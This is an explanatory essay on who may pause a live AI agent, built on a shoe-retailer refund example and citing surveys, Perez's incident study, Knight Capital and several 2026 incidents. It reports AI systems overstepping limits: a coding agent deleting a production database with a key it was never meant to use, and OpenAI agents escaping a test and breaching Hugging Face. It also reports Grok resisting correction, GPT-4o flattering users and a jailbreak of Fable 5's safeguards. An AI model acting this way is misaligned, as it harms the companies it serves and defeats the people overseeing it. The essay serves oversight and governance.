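# Who May Pause a Live AI Agent: Decision Rights and Stop-the-Line Authority in Companies

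## What does it mean to pause a live AI agent, and what is a right to do so?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as selling products, issuing refunds, booking deliveries or making payments, with little human approval of each step. Pausing an agent means halting some or all of its work in a way that someone can later undo. A pause usually costs money immediately because it halts work the company wanted done, so the company has to settle who may order one. A decision right is the recognised power to make a given decision without asking anyone else first. Factories have an older name for one such right, stop-the-line authority, which is the power of people working on a production line to halt it.

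Suppose an online shoe retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers, take orders and grant refunds. Company policy allows refunds only on unworn shoes within 30 days. One Friday evening, for reasons nobody yet knows, the agent starts refunding shoes that customers bought last year and have worn since. Nothing crashes, orders keep coming in, and no alarm covers refunds that the payment system accepts as valid. A support worker is the first to notice, when she reads three chats in a row in which the agent agreed to refunds she would have refused.

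A sound agent earns the retailer $20,000 an hour, so pausing all of it by mistake (a false pause) loses that much per hour. Leaving a faulty agent running (a missed pause) costs $180,000 an hour more than pausing it, or $3,000 a minute, after accounting for the shoes it still sells. If the support worker is right and her message sits unread for ten minutes, the delay costs $30,000. Pausing a sound agent for ten minutes to check it costs about $3,300, and probably less, since some customers will come back later in the evening.

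Real companies rarely have such exact numbers, and on that Friday nobody knows which of the two situations they are in. They can only guess how likely a fault is and compare that with the break-even probability, at which pausing and continuing cost the same on average.

### What the agent can touch

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from six national cyber security agencies, describes an agent as a model joined to tools, outside data, memory and a planning process. The retailer's agent can read the order database, change customer records, send emails and instruct the payment provider. The program around the model carries out these actions. A model asked to send an email only emits a request, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of the power to halt machines. The program holds the email account and sends the message.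 Because the program is conventional software, someone can stop it, whatever the model produces, by revoking a password or digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection.

An agent can reach whatever the program's keys give access to, which may be more than anyone intended. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, along with all the backups. According to the founder's account, relayed in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent had hit a problem with its own credentials, found a digital key stored elsewhere in the system, and used it. The company later restored part of the data.

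Nobody can pause an agent within nine seconds, so protection against harm this fast has to be in place beforehand. The six agencies therefore recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and requiring a person's approval before any action where an error would do serious harm. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It is debatable whether the retailer's agent meets that standard, because one wrong refund is a small matter but several thousand in an evening would be serious.

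### Sizes of pause

A pause can cover one task, one tool, one group of customers or the whole agent. If the agent sells shoes, for example, someone could hold the refund on one order while the agent continues its other work, or switch off its refund tool while it keeps selling. Someone could also pause the agent only for customers whose purchases are more than 30 days old and send them to human staff.

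Which of these a company can actually carry out depends on its software, and the ordinary controls are patchier than the word "pause" suggests. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults that spread between agents, compares the controls that come built into common agent software:

- In A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, an operator can cancel one task at a time. There is no command to cancel them all, and no guarantee that a cancellation succeeds.
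- CrewAI, a toolkit for building groups of agents, has limits on running time and on the number of steps but no stop command.
- OpenAI's Agents SDK lets an operator cancel a run, yet some kinds of tool, once started, run on to the end.
- Under the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, the receiver of a cancel request may ignore it.

A retailer relying on these would do better to put its switch for stopping refunds elsewhere, such as at the payment provider, where it can withdraw the agent's permission to issue them.

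The largest pause may involve more than stopping the agent's own program. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to make sure they can halt an agent at once, if necessary by cutting its network access and its link to the machines that run the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The smallest pause that covers the fault is the least disruptive, but choosing it requires knowing how far the fault extends. The support worker knows that refunds have gone wrong, but not whether the same agent is also handing out discounts. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that when the record of an agent's tasks is incomplete, operators may have to interrupt unrelated work to stop the affected part. The paper concerns agents under test, but the same should hold for live agents.

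Companies sometimes suspend an entire agent over a small fault. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription, suspended its customer-service agent in 2026. A typing error in an email had quoted the new price for 24 rolls instead of 48. When a customer asked about it, the agent confirmed that the price would more than double. Suspending the agent stopped it from confirming the error to anyone else but could not correct the email.

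### What a pause leaves behind

The running cost of $3,000 a minute stops only if the pause takes hold everywhere, and several things can outlast it.

Pausing an agent does not undo what it has already done. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has passed a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and somebody has to check whether it is pending, completed or still possible to stop. Records the agent has already changed stay changed. At the retailer, refunds that the agent issued at 8:59 may still reach customers' bank accounts after a pause at 9:00.

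Work can also continue after the agent stops. *Safe AI Evaluation* lists three ways this can happen: the agent may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled an action for later, or launched a program that runs independently. Stopping the agent can even trigger an action, if another program is set to act when the agent's regular signal stops. Suppose the retailer keeps a standby copy of its agent that takes over when the main one's signal stops. Pausing the main agent would activate the standby, which has the same instructions and very likely the same fault. The paper recommends disabling whatever depends on the signal before stopping the agent, which requires somebody to know about that dependency.

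*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which sets out how the software around a model should behave, describes a stop as a race against tools that are about to start, retries, helper programs and open requests for approval. If the software checks for a stop only once per step, a tool can start after the stop has been ordered. Checking before every tool start and every new request to the model prevents this but requires more checks. Open approval requests are easy to forget. If the agent has asked a supervisor to approve a $400 refund and the request stays on her screen after the pause, she may approve it an hour later and the money may go out. Under the paper's standard, a stop therefore also withdraws every open request.

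A company may still be bound by promises an agent made before it was paused. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer 812.02 Canadian dollars after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and that the tribunal rejected this argument. This is one decision over a small sum, and other courts may rule differently. But the retailer should assume that it may still owe a customer a refund the agent promised at 8:59.

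### Six decisions that people run together

The people at the retailer face six decisions that evening about stopping the agent, and someone with the right to make one of them may not have the right to make the others.

| Decision | What it does | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fault | Puts a problem in front of someone who may act; the agent keeps running | The support worker sends the three chats to the engineers |
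| Pausing | Halts some or all of the work, reversibly | Someone switches off refunds |
| Narrowing what the agent may do | Lets the work continue within tighter limits | Refunds above $50 now need a person's approval |
| Refusing a pause | Keeps the agent running after someone has asked for a halt | A manager replies that the refunds look like a promotion |
| Declaring an emergency | Changes who is in charge and who must respond; halts nothing by itself | Someone opens an incident and calls colleagues at home |
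| Restarting | Puts the paused agent back to work | Someone turns refunds on again |

There is no sharp line between pausing an agent and narrowing its job. A retailer that stops its agent from issuing refunds for an hour has paused refunds, but if they stay off for a month, it has in effect given the agent a smaller job. The difference matters because people tend to expect a pause to end, and a narrower job can become permanent without anyone choosing it. Software can also narrow the job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when unexpected behaviour appears, in which case whoever wrote the rule has made the decision.

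Companies most easily overlook the decision to refuse a pause. If the support worker's message gets no reply, the agent keeps running at the same $3,000 a minute, just as if a manager had said no, and afterwards nobody can name the person who chose that. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC's May 2026 advice urges teams to settle before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. That list does not include who can refuse a pause or who can restart the agent. The Gulf News article adds the restart, recommending that businesses agree on both the stop and the restart before anything goes wrong.

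### Technical access and the right to use it

Four roles at the retailer have a claim to some of these decisions.

The on-call engineer, whose turn it is to answer alerts about the live system at any hour, can switch off refunds in under a minute but has never read the refund policy. The product owner, the manager responsible for the agent's business results, including revenue, would know at once whether the odd refunds were part of a promotion, but a pause reduces the sales figures on which her superiors judge her. Risk and compliance staff check the business's risks and whether it follows the rules, and are not responsible for revenue. At this retailer they work office hours and have no login to the agent. The executive can overrule everyone else but will probably hear about the problem last. The support worker who found the fault holds none of these positions.

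Technical access is the login, permission or switch that a person needs to carry out a pause. A person can have this access without the decision right, and vice versa. The engineer has the switch, but unless the retailer has told him that he may use it on his own judgement, he has access without the right. The product owner may have the right but not know where the switch is. Perez describes an extreme case of access without any right, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because it mistook a stranger for its owner after he changed his display name to match the owner's.

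Perez finds the same split at a larger scale. Those with the legal authority to halt an AI system may lack the technical means, those best placed to see the danger may have neither the authority nor the means, and those who profit from the system may have little reason to interrupt it. One way to divide these roles is California's rule for oil refineries, which deliberately separates reporting from pausing and makes clear who may do each. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

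Perez divides the subject into four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping, and whose knowledge counts. An escalator is his easy case, because a red button halts it, anyone present may press the button, the hazard is in plain view, and no expertise is necessary. AI agents are harder on all four questions. Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and he blames missing authority in some kinds of case and missing technical means in others. He is concerned with law and with how control is divided among the firm that develops a model, the firm that uses it and the firm that runs the machines, but the same questions apply inside one company. At the retailer, they are whether there is a switch for refunds alone, whether the engineer may use it without asking, whether three chats are enough evidence, and whether a support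 worker's reading of the refund policy counts against a dashboard that shows no errors.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause rule for models in training or under test. When the company's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule names who responds and what evidence they need to let the activity continue. It covers OpenAI's most capable models, not shop assistants, and it gives no single team the final decision if the three disagree. The 30-minute limit would not suit every business. The retailer would lose $90,000 by leaving a faulty agent running that long, compared with $10,000 by pausing a sound one while people checked.

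## Who can stop a live agent today?

OpenAI's rule names the teams that must respond and gives them a deadline. Few companies seem to have anything so definite for the AI they already use. For its AI Pulse Poll, ISACA (2026), an international professional association, surveyed more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, cyber security, governance and privacy. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% expected to need longer.

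At the shoe retailer, a missed pause costs $3,000 a minute. At that rate, a company that halts its agent in 55 seconds would lose $2,750, and one that takes 55 minutes would lose $165,000. ISACA's figures count both companies in the third that is confident of stopping an agent within an hour.

### What the ISACA figures measure

ISACA asked individual staff for estimates and did not time any actual halts. This matters most for the 56% who did not know how long a halt would take, because their companies may still be able to do it quickly. At a bank, for example, an auditor may have no idea, while an engineer could halt the agent in a minute.

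ISACA published its European results separately in *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026). It polled 681 professionals in Europe between 6 and 22 February. Of these, 59% did not know how fast their organisation could halt an AI system, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. ISACA takes this to suggest that a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour at most organisations. The answers don't establish that, because an organisation may be able to halt a system quickly even if the respondent doesn't know it. The lack of knowledge is still a problem, since some of these people would help to handle a real incident, and anyone who doesn't know how a halt works will spend the first minutes finding out.

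ISACA's question was also about AI systems in general, including chatbots and fraud filters as well as agents, and about security incidents. The shoe retailer's agent is making bad decisions with permissions it legitimately holds, without any break-in, so a security team might reasonably reply that refunds are not its concern. A company that can respond quickly to a security incident could therefore still have no answer for the support worker.

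In ISACA's (2026) full results, also drawn from the worldwide sample of more than 3,400, only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. The other 88% include respondents whose organisations have a process nobody has tested or no process at all, and presumably some who didn't know. An untested procedure is unreliable because the engineer who needs it may find that the switch has moved or that their login no longer works.

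Among ISACA's respondents, 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, both worldwide and in Europe. Worldwide, 28% named the board or executives, compared with 38% in Europe. Another 18% of the worldwide sample named the chief information or technology officer, and 13% named the chief information security officer. These senior people are answerable for harm after it happens, which is different from having the right to prevent it. ISACA's published figures do not show how many respondents could name the person who may pause a system.

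ISACA also asked how closely people watch what AI does. In the worldwide sample, 36% said humans approve most AI actions before they take effect, 26% said humans review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said humans step in only when alerted. One in five did not know. A person who approves each action can refuse a bad one without any special power to pause the agent. The retailer's refunds are in the group where humans step in only when alerted, but no alert covers them.

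ISACA benefits if companies feel unprepared, because it sells courses and credentials in AI audit, security and risk. It advertises them in the same announcement as the worldwide figures. I would therefore treat the percentages as a rough indication and not rely on the difference between 56% and 59%. The 12% is harder to dismiss, since people in these jobs have some reason to present their own procedures favourably.

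### What has stopped AI systems in practice

The poll measures what people believe would happen, while Perez studied actual incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a non-profit maintains. He coded 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm.

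Under Perez's strict test, a company has stopped an agent only if it acts before the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and bruising, and resumed its patrol once its path was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. A retailer that found out about its agent's refunds on Monday and switched the agent off then would probably fare better, since the agent would still be paying out.

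In the other 241 incidents something did interrupt the system:

- Companies and other private bodies halted it themselves in 76 incidents. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages.
- Government agencies ordered the halt in 58, as when California suspended the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving car company, in 2021.
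- Courts ordered it in 41. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.
- Platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34.
- A technical cut-off inside the system worked in 32.

The most common route was a private decision, accounting for only about 6% of the 1,213 incidents. This category covers everything from an engineer acting alone to a board withdrawing a product, so it doesn't identify who inside companies did the stopping. The route that the phrase "kill switch" suggests was the least common.

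Perez then asked whether somebody could have stopped the other 972, and judged that all of them could have been stopped in principle. In 340, a means of stopping was available but nobody used it. In 506, a means existed but nobody had the authority to use it, and in the remaining 126 the technology was missing. One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scored how likely defendants were to reoffend. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years. Critics documented its errors and brought legal challenges, but no institution had a process for suspending it.

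The proportions reverse for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with limited human supervision. Among agentic systems for which a stop was possible but absent, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the authority in only 5. This is weak evidence that companies with AI agents should worry about switches before authority, because only 6 of the 30 were software agents. The rest were 15 vehicles, 8 robots and one other kind of system. A car about to hit a lorry needs a detector that works in a fraction of a second, whereas the retailer already has a switch for refunds.

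Sorting the incidents by type of harm gives the opposite result for the retailer. When the harm was economic, the missing element was authority in 128 cases and technology in 11. A faulty refund agent is both an agentic system and a cause of economic harm, so it belongs to two groups with conflicting patterns, and six software agents are too few to show which pattern it would follow. Perez calls the breakdown exploratory because he had not preregistered it as a hypothesis.

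The coding also has weaknesses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand. The models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.32 for feasibility, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Perez points out that kappa runs low when most cases fall into a single category. That is a fair defence, but 60% agreement is still not high. He also re-examined 24 harder cases where the models had agreed, and changed the coding of 5.

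No agreement figure exists for the split between missing authority and missing technology, and the split depends heavily on one of Perez's conventions. He coded deepfakes and similar fabricated content as missing legal authority. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is that no software can reliably screen such content in advance would move many of those cases to the technical side. I would put little weight on the 506 and much more on the 972. When Perez resolved the contested cases the other way, the share of incidents with no stop rose from 80% to about 86%.

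Even so, the 80% describes reported harms, which are not a fair sample of everything that goes wrong. The database depends on public reports, and a firm that notices an odd refund and switches off the refund tool ten minutes later has no reason to tell a newspaper. Successful pauses inside companies are probably the events most often missing from the database.

Perez found that only two of 1,213 recorded systems resisted a stop, the case that worries many AI researchers. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting a political theme into unrelated answers and resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. In 2022 a police officer in San Francisco pulled over a driverless Cruise taxi, and the car drove off. The officer had the authority to stop the car but no technical access to it.

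### What the law requires

The law does little to settle who in a company can stop a live agent. Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, from statutes to corporate frameworks, and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service, restricting its use or cutting off a flow of information.

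The EU's AI Act comes closest to specifying who inside a company can stop a live agent. Under its rules for high-risk systems, the firm that supplies the system must build it so that a human overseer can stop it in a safe state. The firm that uses the system assigns that overseer and must itself suspend use in some circumstances. Public authorities may not operate the stop control themselves. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and an agent that handles shoe refunds would probably fall outside it.

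In the United States, Congress has not created any general power to halt AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, had not changed that when Perez published in October. State laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose. A shoe retailer in Ohio may therefore let its support staff pause an AI agent, or allow nobody below the chief executive to do so, without breaking any federal law specifically about halting AI.

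Governments can still reach the retailer's agent indirectly, because it depends on a model that another company runs. EU rules let the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government got the same result without a law written for AI.

### How one order stopped a model for everyone

Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests about cyber security. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic switched off both for all customers.

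The US Department of Commerce had issued an export-control directive. Export controls restrict who may receive sensitive technology, and they can apply to foreigners inside the country as well as abroad. This one barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Perez notes that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

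The 90-minute deadline often cited in Anthropic's case comes from a phone call that preceded the written order. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company until 2:30 p.m. to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it would not describe.

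The letter came later, at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the order took effect at once. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios, which was about four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic may have spent some of that time working out how to comply, so the delay is a poor measure of how fast the company can switch off a model.

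The order covered only foreign nationals, but every customer lost the model, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because the order was already in force, Anthropic could comply only by suspending the model for everyone. The shoe retailer has the same problem when it cannot separate refunds from the rest of the agent's work. Anthropic could, however, suspend one model without the others, so its other models kept running.

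Whether the halt was justified is still in dispute. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models and reports that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but the government has disclosed no specific finding that would let outsiders check its case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the order prevented a missed pause or caused a false one.

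Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, 19 days after the withdrawal. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), published in Fortune, described the return as part of a fragile truce between the company and the administration. Customers who buy Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services had no fixed date, only a promise that Anthropic would re-enable it as quickly as possible.

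The model was slightly different to use when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A software company that had built an agent on Fable 5 in the second week of June would have needed to retest it in July.

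If the shoe retailer's agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have failed that Friday evening even though nothing was wrong with its refunds. Nobody at the retailer would have made the decision or received a warning. At a steady $20,000 an hour, each full day without the agent would have cost $480,000. The retailer could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but it would first have had to check that the model followed the refund policy.

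The retailer might not have known it was exposed. National Law Review warns that the effects reach companies whose tools call the model indirectly, and mentions systems that adopt the latest model automatically. Such a system could have moved the retailer onto Fable 5 during the model's first three days without anyone there choosing it. The Review therefore suggests that companies check which models their systems call, under which names, and what the software does when a model is unavailable.

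That last check matters for stopping an agent as well as for keeping one running. Many companies will want their software to switch to a second model when the first fails, and the case for this is stronger after June 2026. But this fallback makes cutting off the model a less reliable way to pause an agent. If the retailer's engineer blocks the agent's connection to one model, the software may treat this as an outage, switch to another model and keep refunding old shoes.

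### Where a stop has to act

Several companies often share control of a single agent. Suppose the retailer rents its agent software from a vendor, the software runs on an AI company's model, and refunds pass through a payment provider. Each company can stop part of the agent's operation but lacks some of the information that would help it decide when to do so.

| Who | What they can halt | What limits them |
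|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own engineer | The agent's logins, its refund tool or the whole agent | May lack permission from the retailer to act alone |
| The software vendor | The service the agent runs on | Does not know the retailer's refund policy |
| The payment provider | Refunds, whatever the agent does | Sees valid requests, and cannot stop the agent promising refunds in chat |
| The model provider | Access to the model | Cannot tell a wrong refund from a right one, and the software may switch to another model |
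| A government | The model, by ordering its provider to withdraw it | Acts for its own reasons and may stop thousands of businesses that have no fault |

Of the parties in this table, only the retailer has both the refund policy and a switch that stops only refunds. The other four can serve as a backstop if that switch fails, but none is likely to act on three odd chats reported by a support worker. The retailer needs a stop it can operate itself, whatever the contracts say about who may suspend the service.

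The NCSC's *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, a blog post of 20 August 2026 that formal guidance will replace, is relevant to where that stop should be. According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, the advice starts with how much freedom an agent needs. Some agents only make suggestions, some act after a person approves, and some act alone, and the controls should be stronger the more freely the agent acts. The retailer's agent answers customers and grants refunds alone, so its controls should be among the strongest.

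Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the toolkit around it, because these can fail or prove too weak for higher-risk uses. This applies to the pause command too. In tests of six widely used open-source toolkits for building agents, none reliably held back every action while a run was paused, cancelled or timed out. A refund may still go out after the retailer's engineer presses pause and sees "paused" on his screen.

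A stop placed outside the agent avoids this. The NCSC advises organisations to separate, where possible, the agent's program, its supporting systems and the service that runs the model, and warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the controls around it. So the switch should be somewhere the agent's own keys cannot reach. If the login that lets the retailer's agent issue refunds can also change the agent's permissions, the agent could restore its own access after a pause, perhaps only to finish a customer's request. The coding agent at PocketOS also had no plan to do harm when it found a key that nobody had meant it to use.

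If each agent has its own identity, as the NCSC advises, the engineer can cut off one agent without stopping anything else. Many companies will be tempted to let an agent use an employee's account or share a digital key with other software, because this is quicker to set up. But if the retailer's refund agent shares a key with the warehouse system, revoking that key on Friday evening stops deliveries as well as refunds, so the engineer has a reason to hesitate even if the refunds are wrong. The NCSC also wants organisations to use short-lived credentials where they can, which limits the damage from a key that somebody forgets to revoke.

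People outside the company may be the first to notice a faulty agent, and they may be able to block it before its owner can. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to stay within a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four more days to trace the activity to its own agents. Hugging Face therefore could not tell the right company to switch its agents off. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports the NCSC's advice that organisations should make it as easy as possible for others to see whose agent they are dealing with. For the retailer this could be as simple as putting a name and a staffed emergency phone number on every message the agent sends to a supplier.

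That person also needs permission to act. Professional Security quotes Harshil Parikh, a vice president at the security firm Checkmarx, who compares an agent to a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. He says someone must be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting". Checkmarx sells products in this area, but his point does not depend on them. In advice from May 2026, reported by New Business, the NCSC sets a harder requirement, that the people responsible should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". At the retailer, nobody has authorised the engineer to pause the agent, and the product owner has an incentive not to pause it.

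## What happens when the person who sees the problem lacks the authority?

The support worker at the shoe retailer has better evidence of the fault than anyone else that Friday evening, but no authority to pause the agent. Before refunds stop, someone has to notice the fault, reach a person who has that authority, convince them, and carry out the pause. Meanwhile, the agent keeps refunding worn shoes at a cost of $3,000 a minute.

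Suppose she notices the fault 10 minutes after the first bad refund. She messages her supervisor, who has gone home, and then rings the on-call engineer. He could switch refunds off but won't do it without approval from the product owner, who is at dinner and takes 35 minutes to reach. The product owner spends another 15 minutes reading the three chats and asking whether the shoes were part of a promotion before she agrees. The engineer then needs 5 minutes to switch off refunds and check that no more are going out.

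| Step | Worker has to ask | Worker may pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reaching someone with the right to pause | 35 minutes | none |
| Convincing them | 15 minutes | none |
| Carrying out the pause | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 65 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Loss at $3,000 a minute | $195,000 | $45,000 |

Letting the worker pause the agent alone saves $150,000 by removing the time spent reaching and convincing someone with the authority to pause it. It doesn't help her notice the fault sooner. If she had read her first odd chat two hours after the fault began, the retailer would have lost another $330,000 whether or not she could pause the agent herself. A company whose faults go unseen for hours should therefore fix its alarms before it debates who may pause the agent.

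The time spent convincing the product owner has some value because her questions help the retailer catch a false pause, but she can ask them just as well with refunds already off. Fifty minutes of phone calls and questions before the pause cost $150,000 if the agent is faulty, while the same 50 minutes after a pause cost at most about $16,700 if the agent is sound, and probably far less, since it can keep selling shoes while refunds are off.

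### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a morning when its senior staff could see unwanted trades piling up. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock-market regulator, sets out what they saw and when. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The trading software did not use AI, but like the refund agent, it took valid actions that nobody wanted.

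Knight, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had been installing new code on the eight computers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the installation. That computer still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders that arrived on 1 August 2012 triggered it. An earlier change had disabled the check for whether an order was complete, so the program kept trading. While processing 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

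The earliest warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when one of Knight's internal systems began sending a group of staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old program. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that had a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. The account also collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

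The SEC's order does not identify who, if anyone, had the right to disconnect Knight's system, but the SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident. Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the problem while the system kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven computers where it worked, which started the old program on those as well. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect" a malfunctioning system.

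Knight's engineers spent much of the 45 minutes searching for the cause. The retailer's four steps don't include a search because its engineer can switch off refunds without knowing why they have gone wrong. Knight's engineers could presumably have disconnected first and searched afterwards. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, and Knight paid $12 million to settle with the SEC (2013), little more than one minute's loss.

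Knight already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit, but nobody had set up anything similar for the order system. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million. It repaired the system that had used the data but did not look broadly at whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

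### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI staff raised concerns about an update to GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, before its release, but failed to convince the people with the authority to act. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff who spend time with each new model before release, and know how it should behave, had indicated that this one "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified the main problem, that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

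The standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' unease and decided to launch, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing it the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

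OpenAI therefore took about a day to carry out the pause, compared with 5 minutes at the retailer. The quick change on Sunday night was equivalent to switching off refunds while leaving the agent running.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". Its safety tests could already block a launch, but it had used its checks for problems such as deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. It said it would now treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and it committed to blocking launches based on human judgement even when the measured results looked good. A few days earlier, OpenAI's shorter post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had announced the rollback and a plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

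The new policy changes whose knowledge counts, which is one of Perez's four questions about any stop. It is less clear about who may stop a launch. OpenAI did not say whether one uneasy tester is enough to block a launch, or who decides when testers' judgment conflicts with the numbers. It also did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers have doubts about most updates, letting any doubt block a launch would block most updates.

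The support worker has a stronger case than those testers did. Her three chats conflict with a dashboard that shows no errors, just as their impressions conflicted with good test results, but she can point to a written rule about unworn shoes and 30 days. But pausing a live agent costs money immediately, while holding back an update leaves customers with the version they already have.

### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

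When AI agents breached Hugging Face, the company saw the problem and shut them out, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, and it did not yet know they were its own.

Yet OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August 2026, and its shorter companion, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give this sequence:

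| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents in a cyber security test | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
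| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | It began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

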